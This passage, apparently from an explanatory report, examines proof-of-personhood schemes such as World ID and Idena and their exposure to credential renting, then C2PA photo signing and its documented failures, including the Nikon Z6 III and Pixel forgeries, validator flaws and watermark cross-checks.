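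Without identity checks, new accounts cost little more than transaction fees. Bennett and colleagues replayed ten past votes at the DAO Uniswap and found that, under the ordinary rule of one vote per token, an attacker would need about $303 million on average to match all the votes cast. Under quadratic voting, an attacker who split tokens among accounts would need about $75,000.

A personhood check raises the cost of each extra account from a transaction fee to the price of renting someone's credentials. In the model Bennett and colleagues use, an attacker with budget A can buy A ÷ (2√c) votes under quadratic voting, where c is the cost of each extra account, ignoring the one-off setup cost. Making accounts 100 times more expensive therefore makes the attack only ten times more expensive, because the attacker can use fewer accounts and put more tokens in each. This assumes that enough people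 are willing to rent out their credentials. Bennett and colleagues conclude that proof of personhood is necessary but not sufficient, and that it works only where credentials cost more than the attacker stands to gain.

### Expiry, recovery and turning up in person

A system can make credentials expire unless the holder returns to verify again. This hurts a buyer who pays once and loses contact with the seller, but an operator who pays wages can have workers return for each check. Idena required a new test every few weeks and still ended up with such operators, known as puppeteers.

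World's early whitepaper suggested a lighter version, in which the phone compares its user's face with that of the person who enrolled. This would stop a buyer in another country from using a purchased credential without that person, provided the phone ran the right code and its camera input was real. But the whitepaper said nobody can be sure of either. The person who enrolled can also be paid to look into the camera when asked.

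Recovery instead makes a purchased key unreliable. If Ines can cancel a key she has sold and get a new one, a sensible buyer will pay very little for it. If a key earns its buyer $5 a month and sellers typically reclaim theirs after two months, it is worth about $10, however long it might otherwise have lasted. Idena's locked earnings had much the same effect, and Ohlhaver and colleagues argue that blocking sales made continuing control the next best strategy. An operator who pays Ines every month gives her a reason not to reclaim the key. Recovery helps most when someone has stolen her key or forced her to hand it over, provided she knows she can recover it and is free to do so.

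Bryan Ford, a computer scientist at the Swiss university EPFL, has proposed doing without biometrics. At Ford's "pseudonym parties", people gather in many places at the same time, the organisers close the doors, and each person receives one anonymous token on the way out. Nobody can attend two parties at once, so nobody gets two tokens, and the organisers don't need names or scans. This meets Douceur's requirement that a system test every identity at the same moment. It also doesn't rely on puzzles that AI might learn to solve, though corrupt organisers could still hand out extra tokens. But attendees can sell their tokens afterwards, even if a buyer has to pay for an afternoon of someone's time instead of fifteen minutes. People who are ill, at work or looking after children can't attend.

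Idena had more success limiting what rented accounts could do. Each pool counted as one vote, however many accounts it contained. In May 2022, large pools held about 61% of accounts but 2.4% of votes, while people on their own held 27% of accounts and 89% of votes. The operators had joined openly because it saved them from running separate software for every account. The rule protected the voting, but the operators still collected 70% of the rewards.

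This remedy would be hard to apply to World ID. Ohlhaver and colleagues could spot the pools because Idena's ledger was public and the accounts were traceable. World ID's nullifiers prevent anyone from tracking a person across services, or an operator who controls a thousand people. A single service might still detect a thousand accounts behaving alike.

### People the checks turn away

Stricter checks also stop people who are entitled to pass. Some have no passport because they are stateless, and some have injured eyes that a scanner can't read. The false matches calculated earlier would wrongly block more people as the registry grows.

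India's food ration system is very different, but it offers evidence of the harm identity checks can do. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, used large randomised and natural experiments to study the introduction of tougher biometric checks in the state of Jharkhand. Corruption fell, but between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate recipients lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms.

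That figure can't be applied to World ID, because Jharkhand's reforms controlled access to food that people were already entitled to, while a person refused by an Orb may lose only access to a forum. The study is more relevant to services that might later make a personhood credential compulsory. It also shows why a fall in fraud isn't enough to judge such a system, since fraud figures don't include the people it wrongly turns away.

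### Consent, payment and deletion

World regularly gives people with a World ID small amounts of its own cryptocurrency. These payments attract new users, but they also make a credential worth renting. In January 2025 Brazil's data protection authority ordered World to stop paying for iris scans because payment could interfere with free consent. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered the deletion of biometric data collected there. It found that the project had not carried out an adequate data protection impact assessment and had used cryptocurrency to induce consent.

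In December 2024 the data protection regulator in Bavaria, where World has its European base, ordered World to provide a deletion procedure that complies with EU law. World appealed, arguing that a court should decide whether its privacy technology makes the data anonymous, in which case the right to deletion would not apply.

This dispute is central to the system because a full right to be forgotten and a lifetime limit of one credential can't both hold. If Ines can have every trace of her iris code deleted, she can return to an Orb the next day and enrol as a new person, because the duplicate check has nothing to compare her with. If World keeps enough to recognise her, it is hard to see how the data is anonymous in the ordinary sense, even when no single operator can read it. A regulator could accept a compromise, such as letting World keep the code for a fixed period.

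### When one identity is too few

Buterin argues in a 2025 essay that World ID could make it harder to keep separate accounts, even if every scan were accurate and nobody rented out a key. Many people have one account under their own name and another for things they don't want an employer or relatives to see. Today an ordinary person can open about five Google accounts without much trouble, but a social network that required World ID could limit each person to one. The protocol's separate nullifiers for separate actions could soften this, but Buterin expects most companies to choose one account per person because it is simpler and suits their business.

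Zero-knowledge proofs also can't protect someone who is forced to reveal their secret, which a government or employer could use to find all their accounts. Buterin describes a partial defence in which the user and the site compute the identifier together, so the user can't prove which account is theirs without the site's help. This makes coercion harder, but the site has to stay online and cooperate.

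Adler and colleagues would let people hold one credential from each of several issuers. Buterin argues that any well-known fixed number is risky, because if everyone has five identities, a coercer can demand all five. People also need spare identities because pseudonyms are easily linked to their owners. Singling out one person in the world takes only 33 bits of information, since 2<sup>33</sup> is about 8.6 billion, and AI tools can gather those bits from someone's choice of words and posting times.

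Selling identities at a fixed price would favour the rich. Buterin imagines one user with ten times another's resources. The richer user can buy ten times as many votes, and each vote is worth ten times as much to them because they have ten times as much at stake, so their votes are worth 100 times as much in total. To balance this, Buterin suggests that N identities should cost N². If one identity cost $1, ten would cost $100 and a thousand would cost $1 million. Most people could then afford a few pseudonyms but not thousands.

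A fee that rises with each account is hard to charge. Bennett and colleagues point out that it requires knowing which accounts belong to the same person, which pseudonyms are supposed to hide. As a practical substitute, Buterin proposes that services accept many kinds of identity, such as passports, biometric IDs, accounts with large companies and vouching by a community. Most people have some of these, and each additional kind takes more effort to get. Someone whose eyes can't be scanned may still have a passport, and a coercer can't be sure of knowing every identity a victim has.

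For ordinary websites, that seems a better default than a single universal ID, but it is less convincing against organised fraud. The rising cost applies to one person collecting their own identities. An operator who hires people pays roughly the same for each of them, or less as the business grows, as Idena's operators did.

Buterin's alternative would also fail if one kind of ID gained nearly the whole market, because services could then accept only that ID. Tiago Sada, the chief product officer of Tools for Humanity, told Axios that World ID is meant to work more like a replacement for CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots. CAPTCHAs are almost everywhere, so if World ID replaced them, it would create the situation Buterin warns against.

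Buterin would prefer projects like World to merge with networks based on vouching. Millions of verified people could serve as starting points, and the network could grow through their acquaintances. But an operator with a thousand rented credentials could also use them as starting points, and vouch for people who don't exist.

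## How cameras sign photographs and how the signatures have been abused

A signing camera can fail in the same way as a rented World ID, which is a genuine key under someone else's control. C2PA's standard puts a key in the camera or phone, so the signature is only as trustworthy as the maker's control over what the key signs. Suppose Ines photographs a flooded street with a Google Pixel 10, and a newspaper reader sees the picture a week later.

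### From the shutter to the signature

When Ines presses the shutter, the camera app adds a signed record, which C2PA calls a manifest, to the picture file. The manifest contains assertions, such as the statement that a camera captured the picture. One assertion holds a hash of the file. The hash has to skip the manifest's own bytes, and the standard lets software skip other bytes too. The app then hashes the assertions, lists the results in a short summary called the claim, and signs the claim. If someone changes a pixel, the picture no longer matches its hash, and if they change the hash to fit, the signature fails.

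A signature is worth little unless the key belongs to a real camera app. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) describes how Google tries to ensure this. The phone makes its signing keys inside the Titan M2, a separate security chip that strongly resists attempts to extract them. It then sends Google an attestation, a hardware-backed report on its own condition. Google's certificate authority uses the report to check whether the phone is genuine, whether it started up with an approved version of Android, and how recent its security updates are. It also checks that the request comes from the real camera app and that the key is in the chip. It issues a certificate only after these checks.

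Each key signs a single photograph. If Ines's phone reused a key, anyone could match a picture she posted under her own name with one she posted anonymously.

The certificate will expire, so the phone also adds a timestamp to show that it signed the picture while the certificate was valid. Most devices have to contact an online timestamp authority for this. The Pixel 10 can do it offline, using a protected clock that the phone's owner can't change.

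C2PA rates how well products protect their keys, and the Pixel's camera app has the highest rating defined so far, Assurance Level 2. Lynch and Hanna say this protection depends on the app and operating system being intact, and therefore on current security patches.

### From the phone to the reader

Ines crops the picture in Google Photos. According to Google, the app adds the edit to the existing record and signs it. If the newspaper's software supports the standard, it can add its own changes to the record.

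The reader's software, called a validator, recomputes the hash, checks the signatures and traces each certificate to an authority on a list of trusted signers. If every check passes, the reader can see that a camera took the picture and which edits followed.

Often there is no record left to check. C2PA says that its design doesn't prevent someone from removing a record. Android Authority's *It's surprisingly easy to remove Google's digital AI watermark* (2025) describes a test of this on a Pixel 10 Pro. One command stripped the record from an AI-edited photograph but left the date and camera details, and neither Google Photos nor the Content Credentials website then showed any sign of AI. Both tools detected a record moved from one picture to another, because its hash didn't match the new picture, but a forger who wants to hide the use of AI only has to remove the record.

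Innocent handling can do the same damage, because recompressing or converting a file breaks the hash even if the picture looks identical (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026, *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*). A social network that shrinks every upload therefore has to sign a new record or leave the picture without a valid one.

Even a record that survives may be hard to find. Google Messages began displaying Content Credentials in 2026, on Android only. To see them, the recipient has to hold down on the picture, tap "Info" and look for "How this was made" (Sood, 2026, *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*). Few people will do that for a picture they have no reason to doubt, and those who do will find no history if the file has no record.

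### A photograph taken with the lens cap on

DIYPhotography's *What is Content Authenticity in photos, and why does it matter?* reports that the Russian security firm ElcomSoft broke Canon's earlier photo authentication system in 2010 and Nikon's in 2011. Nikon's C2PA service, which reached the Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025, failed within about a week without anyone needing to break the cryptography.

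The photographer Adam Horshack had two Nikon Z6 III cameras and turned on signing in only one. He used the other to photograph a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!" He then had the signing camera combine that picture with a new exposure taken with its lens cap on, which added only a black frame. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reports that the camera signed the result and that a public verification tool accepted it. The same trick would have worked with an AI-generated image.

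Nikon suspended the service and, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*, said it would revoke every certificate it had issued. Revoking them all also removes the proof of authenticity for photographers who had used the service honestly.

Revoking certificates didn't fully solve the problem either. The heise online article *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* reports that cameras already set up for signing kept signing photos until they next connected to Nikon's online service. Online validators, which Nikon didn't control, accepted those photos because they didn't normally check whether a certificate had been revoked.

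### Where the standard falls short

The standard itself partly caused the validators' behaviour. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz et al., 2026) examines version 2.2 of the specification, several validators and C2PA's certification programme. The paper also presents the first formal-methods analysis of the core protocols, which uses mathematical models to find out what an attacker could do without breaking the cryptography.

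Golaszewski and colleagues judged C2PA against five goals. C2PA claims to meet the first two in the table, and the researchers argue that any such system also needs to meet the other three. They conclude that C2PA meets none of them.

| Goal | Main fault |
| --- | --- |
| Validators detect changes to the record | They may accept a new record signed with a revoked key |
| Validators detect changes to the protected part of the file | They may accept an altered file signed with a revoked key |
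| Camera and validator agree on the time of signing | An attacker can replace the timestamp |
| Validators agree with one another | Some give opposite verdicts on the same file |
| Validators detect changes anywhere in the file | The hash can leave out some of the bytes |

The timestamp fault comes from the order of the steps. The camera signs the record, and the timestamp authority then signs that signature together with the time. The camera's signed data doesn't refer to the timestamp, so anyone can remove the timestamp and get another. An honest authority stamps only the current time, so the new timestamp would make a picture look newer than it is, and someone could pass off Ines's flood as this week's. Golaszewski and colleagues suggest including timestamped evidence in the data that the camera signs.

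The C2PA standard makes checking for revoked certificates optional, for privacy reasons. The permitted method is to ask a server about a specific certificate, which reveals what the viewer is looking at. For a Pixel photograph, whose certificate covers only that picture, it would reveal the exact image. Validators could instead download a list of all revoked certificates and search it privately, but C2PA forbids this. Golaszewski and colleagues want that ban lifted. They have a good case, though the list could be very long if each photograph has its own certificate.

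They say that failing to check whether a certificate has been revoked defeats all five goals. That is true only once an attacker has a compromised key, as had already happened with Nikon. Months after Nikon revoked the certificate, Adobe's validator still marked a forged Z6 III picture as valid. Another validator, Verifieddit, marked it as invalid, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

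Leaving some bytes unprotected also helps privacy. The Pixel 10 Pro leaves a photograph's GPS location out of the hash so that its owner can delete the location later without invalidating the signature. Golaszewski and colleagues replaced the location with a false one, and a validator displayed it without a warning. If someone changed the town in Ines's picture this way, the reader would see a valid signature beside the wrong town.

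A record can fail verification even when nobody has attacked it. An image from a pilot scheme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later, partly because a certificate had expired. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

The certification programme might not catch any of this. Golaszewski and colleagues found that it relies largely on companies' own reports and doesn't examine how products work or inspect their source code. They credit the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard, released in January 2026, with adopting some of their suggestions. Version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of their remaining concerns. They advise against relying on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

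### Getting the chip to sign a fake

The Pixel's design should have avoided Nikon's mistake, because Google checks both the phone and the app before certifying a key. On 25 August 2026 the security researcher David Buchanan published an AI-generated image that a public verification site accepted as an unedited photograph from the Pixel camera app. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) also links to a forged video that YouTube labelled as "captured with a camera".

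The phone's security chip keeps its keys secret, and Buchanan did not extract one. But the chip signs data that the phone's software gives it and cannot check whether the data came from the lens. Someone with complete control of the operating system can therefore pose as the camera app and submit any file for signing.

Attestation is meant to prevent this by refusing certificates to phones with altered software. It checks whether the phone started up in an approved state and which security update it has. An attacker who exploits a flaw after start-up changes neither, so Google keeps certifying the phone's new keys. Single-use keys don't help, because the attacker can get a new one for each forgery.

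Google can patch software flaws, but Buchanan writes that working attacks were already public for fully updated Pixels. Buchanan tested a public software attack on the Pixel 8a and 9a. Governments and forensics companies also collect unreported flaws. Other attacks physically disturb the phone's hardware, and Buchanan argues that updates mostly can't fix those on phones already sold. An early version of one such attack worked on a cheap Samsung phone until a security update stopped it, but Buchanan says it still works on Pixels.

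Google appears to have removed the label from the YouTube video, and Buchanan then linked to another forgery. Neither Google nor C2PA seems to have published a formal reply, although Buchanan says they had at least 90 days' notice. Lynch and Hanna had written a year earlier that Google was helping C2PA define future assurance levels with protection deeper in the hardware. A chip that received pictures directly from the image sensor would be harder to feed a forged picture, but it would help only people who bought a new phone.

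One person with a compromised phone could sign pictures for thousands of customers, so most people who post fakes won't need to take over a phone themselves. Google might struggle to identify the phone or cancel all its certificates, because it designed the system so that nobody could link one photograph to another.

### True signatures on misleading pictures

Even if engineers fixed all of these problems, someone could still use a working camera to sign a photograph of a screen showing an AI-generated flood. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* partly addresses this for still photographs by checking whether the subject was three-dimensional or a flat image on a screen. This makes the simplest trick harder, but a scene staged with real actors would pass the check because it is three-dimensional too.

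A false caption can make a signed photograph misleading without altering it. If someone reposts Ines's photograph as a picture of a different flood, its pixels and signature are still genuine. Footen, Silverman and Michael (2026), in *Why Content Provenance Won’t Solve the Trust Problem*, accept that viewers must still decide what to believe even when footage is real. They defend provenance as necessary infrastructure that makes media more transparent, but don't expect it to restore trust by itself.

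The record can also mislead by leaving something out. Many AI image generators add an invisible watermark, a pattern in the pixels that a detector can read. Nemecek and colleagues watermarked AI-generated images, then attached signed records that mentioned only an edit in a photo editor. The records passed verification, while the detector correctly identified the images as AI-generated. They call such an image an "authenticated fake". C2PA allows this because it doesn't require signers to declare that AI made a picture.

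They propose running both checks and flagging any file whose watermark indicates AI but whose valid record doesn't. This classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including 1,500 that the researchers had first compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. The detector checked for a known 256-bit code and counted it as present if more than about three-quarters of the bits matched. Random bits would match that well less than once in a quadrillion tries, so a perfect score is not surprising when the testers know which code to look for. The researchers also signed with a certificate they had made themselves, which a public list of trusted signers would not include. A real forger would need a trusted program that let the forger describe the edit falsely.

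Watermark detectors are less dependable outside the laboratory. Google opened its detector to the public in October 2026, but it recognises only images from the tools of Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao (Novak, 2026, *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*). Two weeks later, Full Fact (2026) reported that the detector had flagged five images that politicians had shared as AI-made or AI-edited, although the people who posted them said they were neither. Google then updated the tool. When a record and a watermark disagree, the error may be in the watermark reading.

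### Photographers who cannot sign or dare not

Google doesn't want to label only AI pictures, because research shows that people then assume everything unlabelled is real. Lynch and Hanna prefer to separate media with proof of how they were made from media without it. But most genuine photographs have no such proof, including everything Ines took with her old phone. If readers learn to distrust pictures without proof, they will distrust people who can't afford a recent phone, much as a strict identity check turns away people without passports.

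Others have a phone that signs photographs but can't risk using that feature. Masnick (2026) retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS about a filmmaker whose distributors require C2PA-enabled software. She gave her name, email address and country when she installed it. Later she films evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass it to reporters anonymously. Google designed the Pixel's single-use keys for this kind of problem, but they can't protect her if her editing program ties the footage to her account. She can strip the record, but that also removes the evidence that her footage is real.

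Zero-knowledge proofs could let an editor crop a signed photograph and still show that it came from the original. Take the four-pixel photograph from earlier, with values of 200, 13, 94 and 60, a hash of 4 and a signature of 16. Suppose the last two pixels show a witness's face, and an editor publishes only the 200 and the 13. The signature no longer fits, because the cropped picture has a hash of 15. But the editor can prove, without revealing the hidden pixels, that two pixels exist which give the signed hash of 4 when combined with the published ones. In this toy version many pairs would work, so the proof would be weak evidence. With a real hash function, nobody could find a substitute for the original pixels.

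The same method can cover resizing, blurring and other permitted edits, and it can hide which camera signed the original. Readers no longer have to trust the editing program's record of the edits. Such proofs take far more computing than an ordinary signature, especially for large photographs and video. They also prove only that the published picture came from a signed original, so a crop of one of Buchanan's forgeries would pass.

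### When the publisher signs

Much of the trouble so far comes from relying on millions of devices in strangers' hands to authenticate their own recordings. A broadcaster can instead sign its footage with a key it guards. The signature shows only that the footage is the broadcaster's, so viewers still rely on the broadcaster's reputation and checking.

*ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* (小寺, 2026), a Japanese article on AI disinformation in Ukraine, argues that C2PA's role has reversed. People once hoped it would expose fakes, but fakes now look so good that the practical task is to sign what is genuine. The article gives the example of Ukraine's public broadcaster, which has faced disinformation throughout the war. If such a broadcaster signs a report from a bombed town, a newsroom that receives a copy through a messaging app can confirm who issued it and that nobody has altered it since, provided the record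 survives. A secure website can't provide this check once the file has left the site.

Government Communications' *Content Credentials* describes a British government trial, announced in October 2026, of signing some of its own content. Poynter reports that news and human rights investigators have begun testing such techniques on evidence of war crimes. They may one day have to show a court that a file hasn't changed since they received it.

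小寺 notes that Adobe Premiere can handle the records but specialist news-editing programs can't, and that broadcasters need to measure how many records survive their production process. Until nearly all do, an unsigned clip with the broadcaster's logo could be a fake or a real report that lost its record. The viewer's best check is still to look for the clip on the broadcaster's website.
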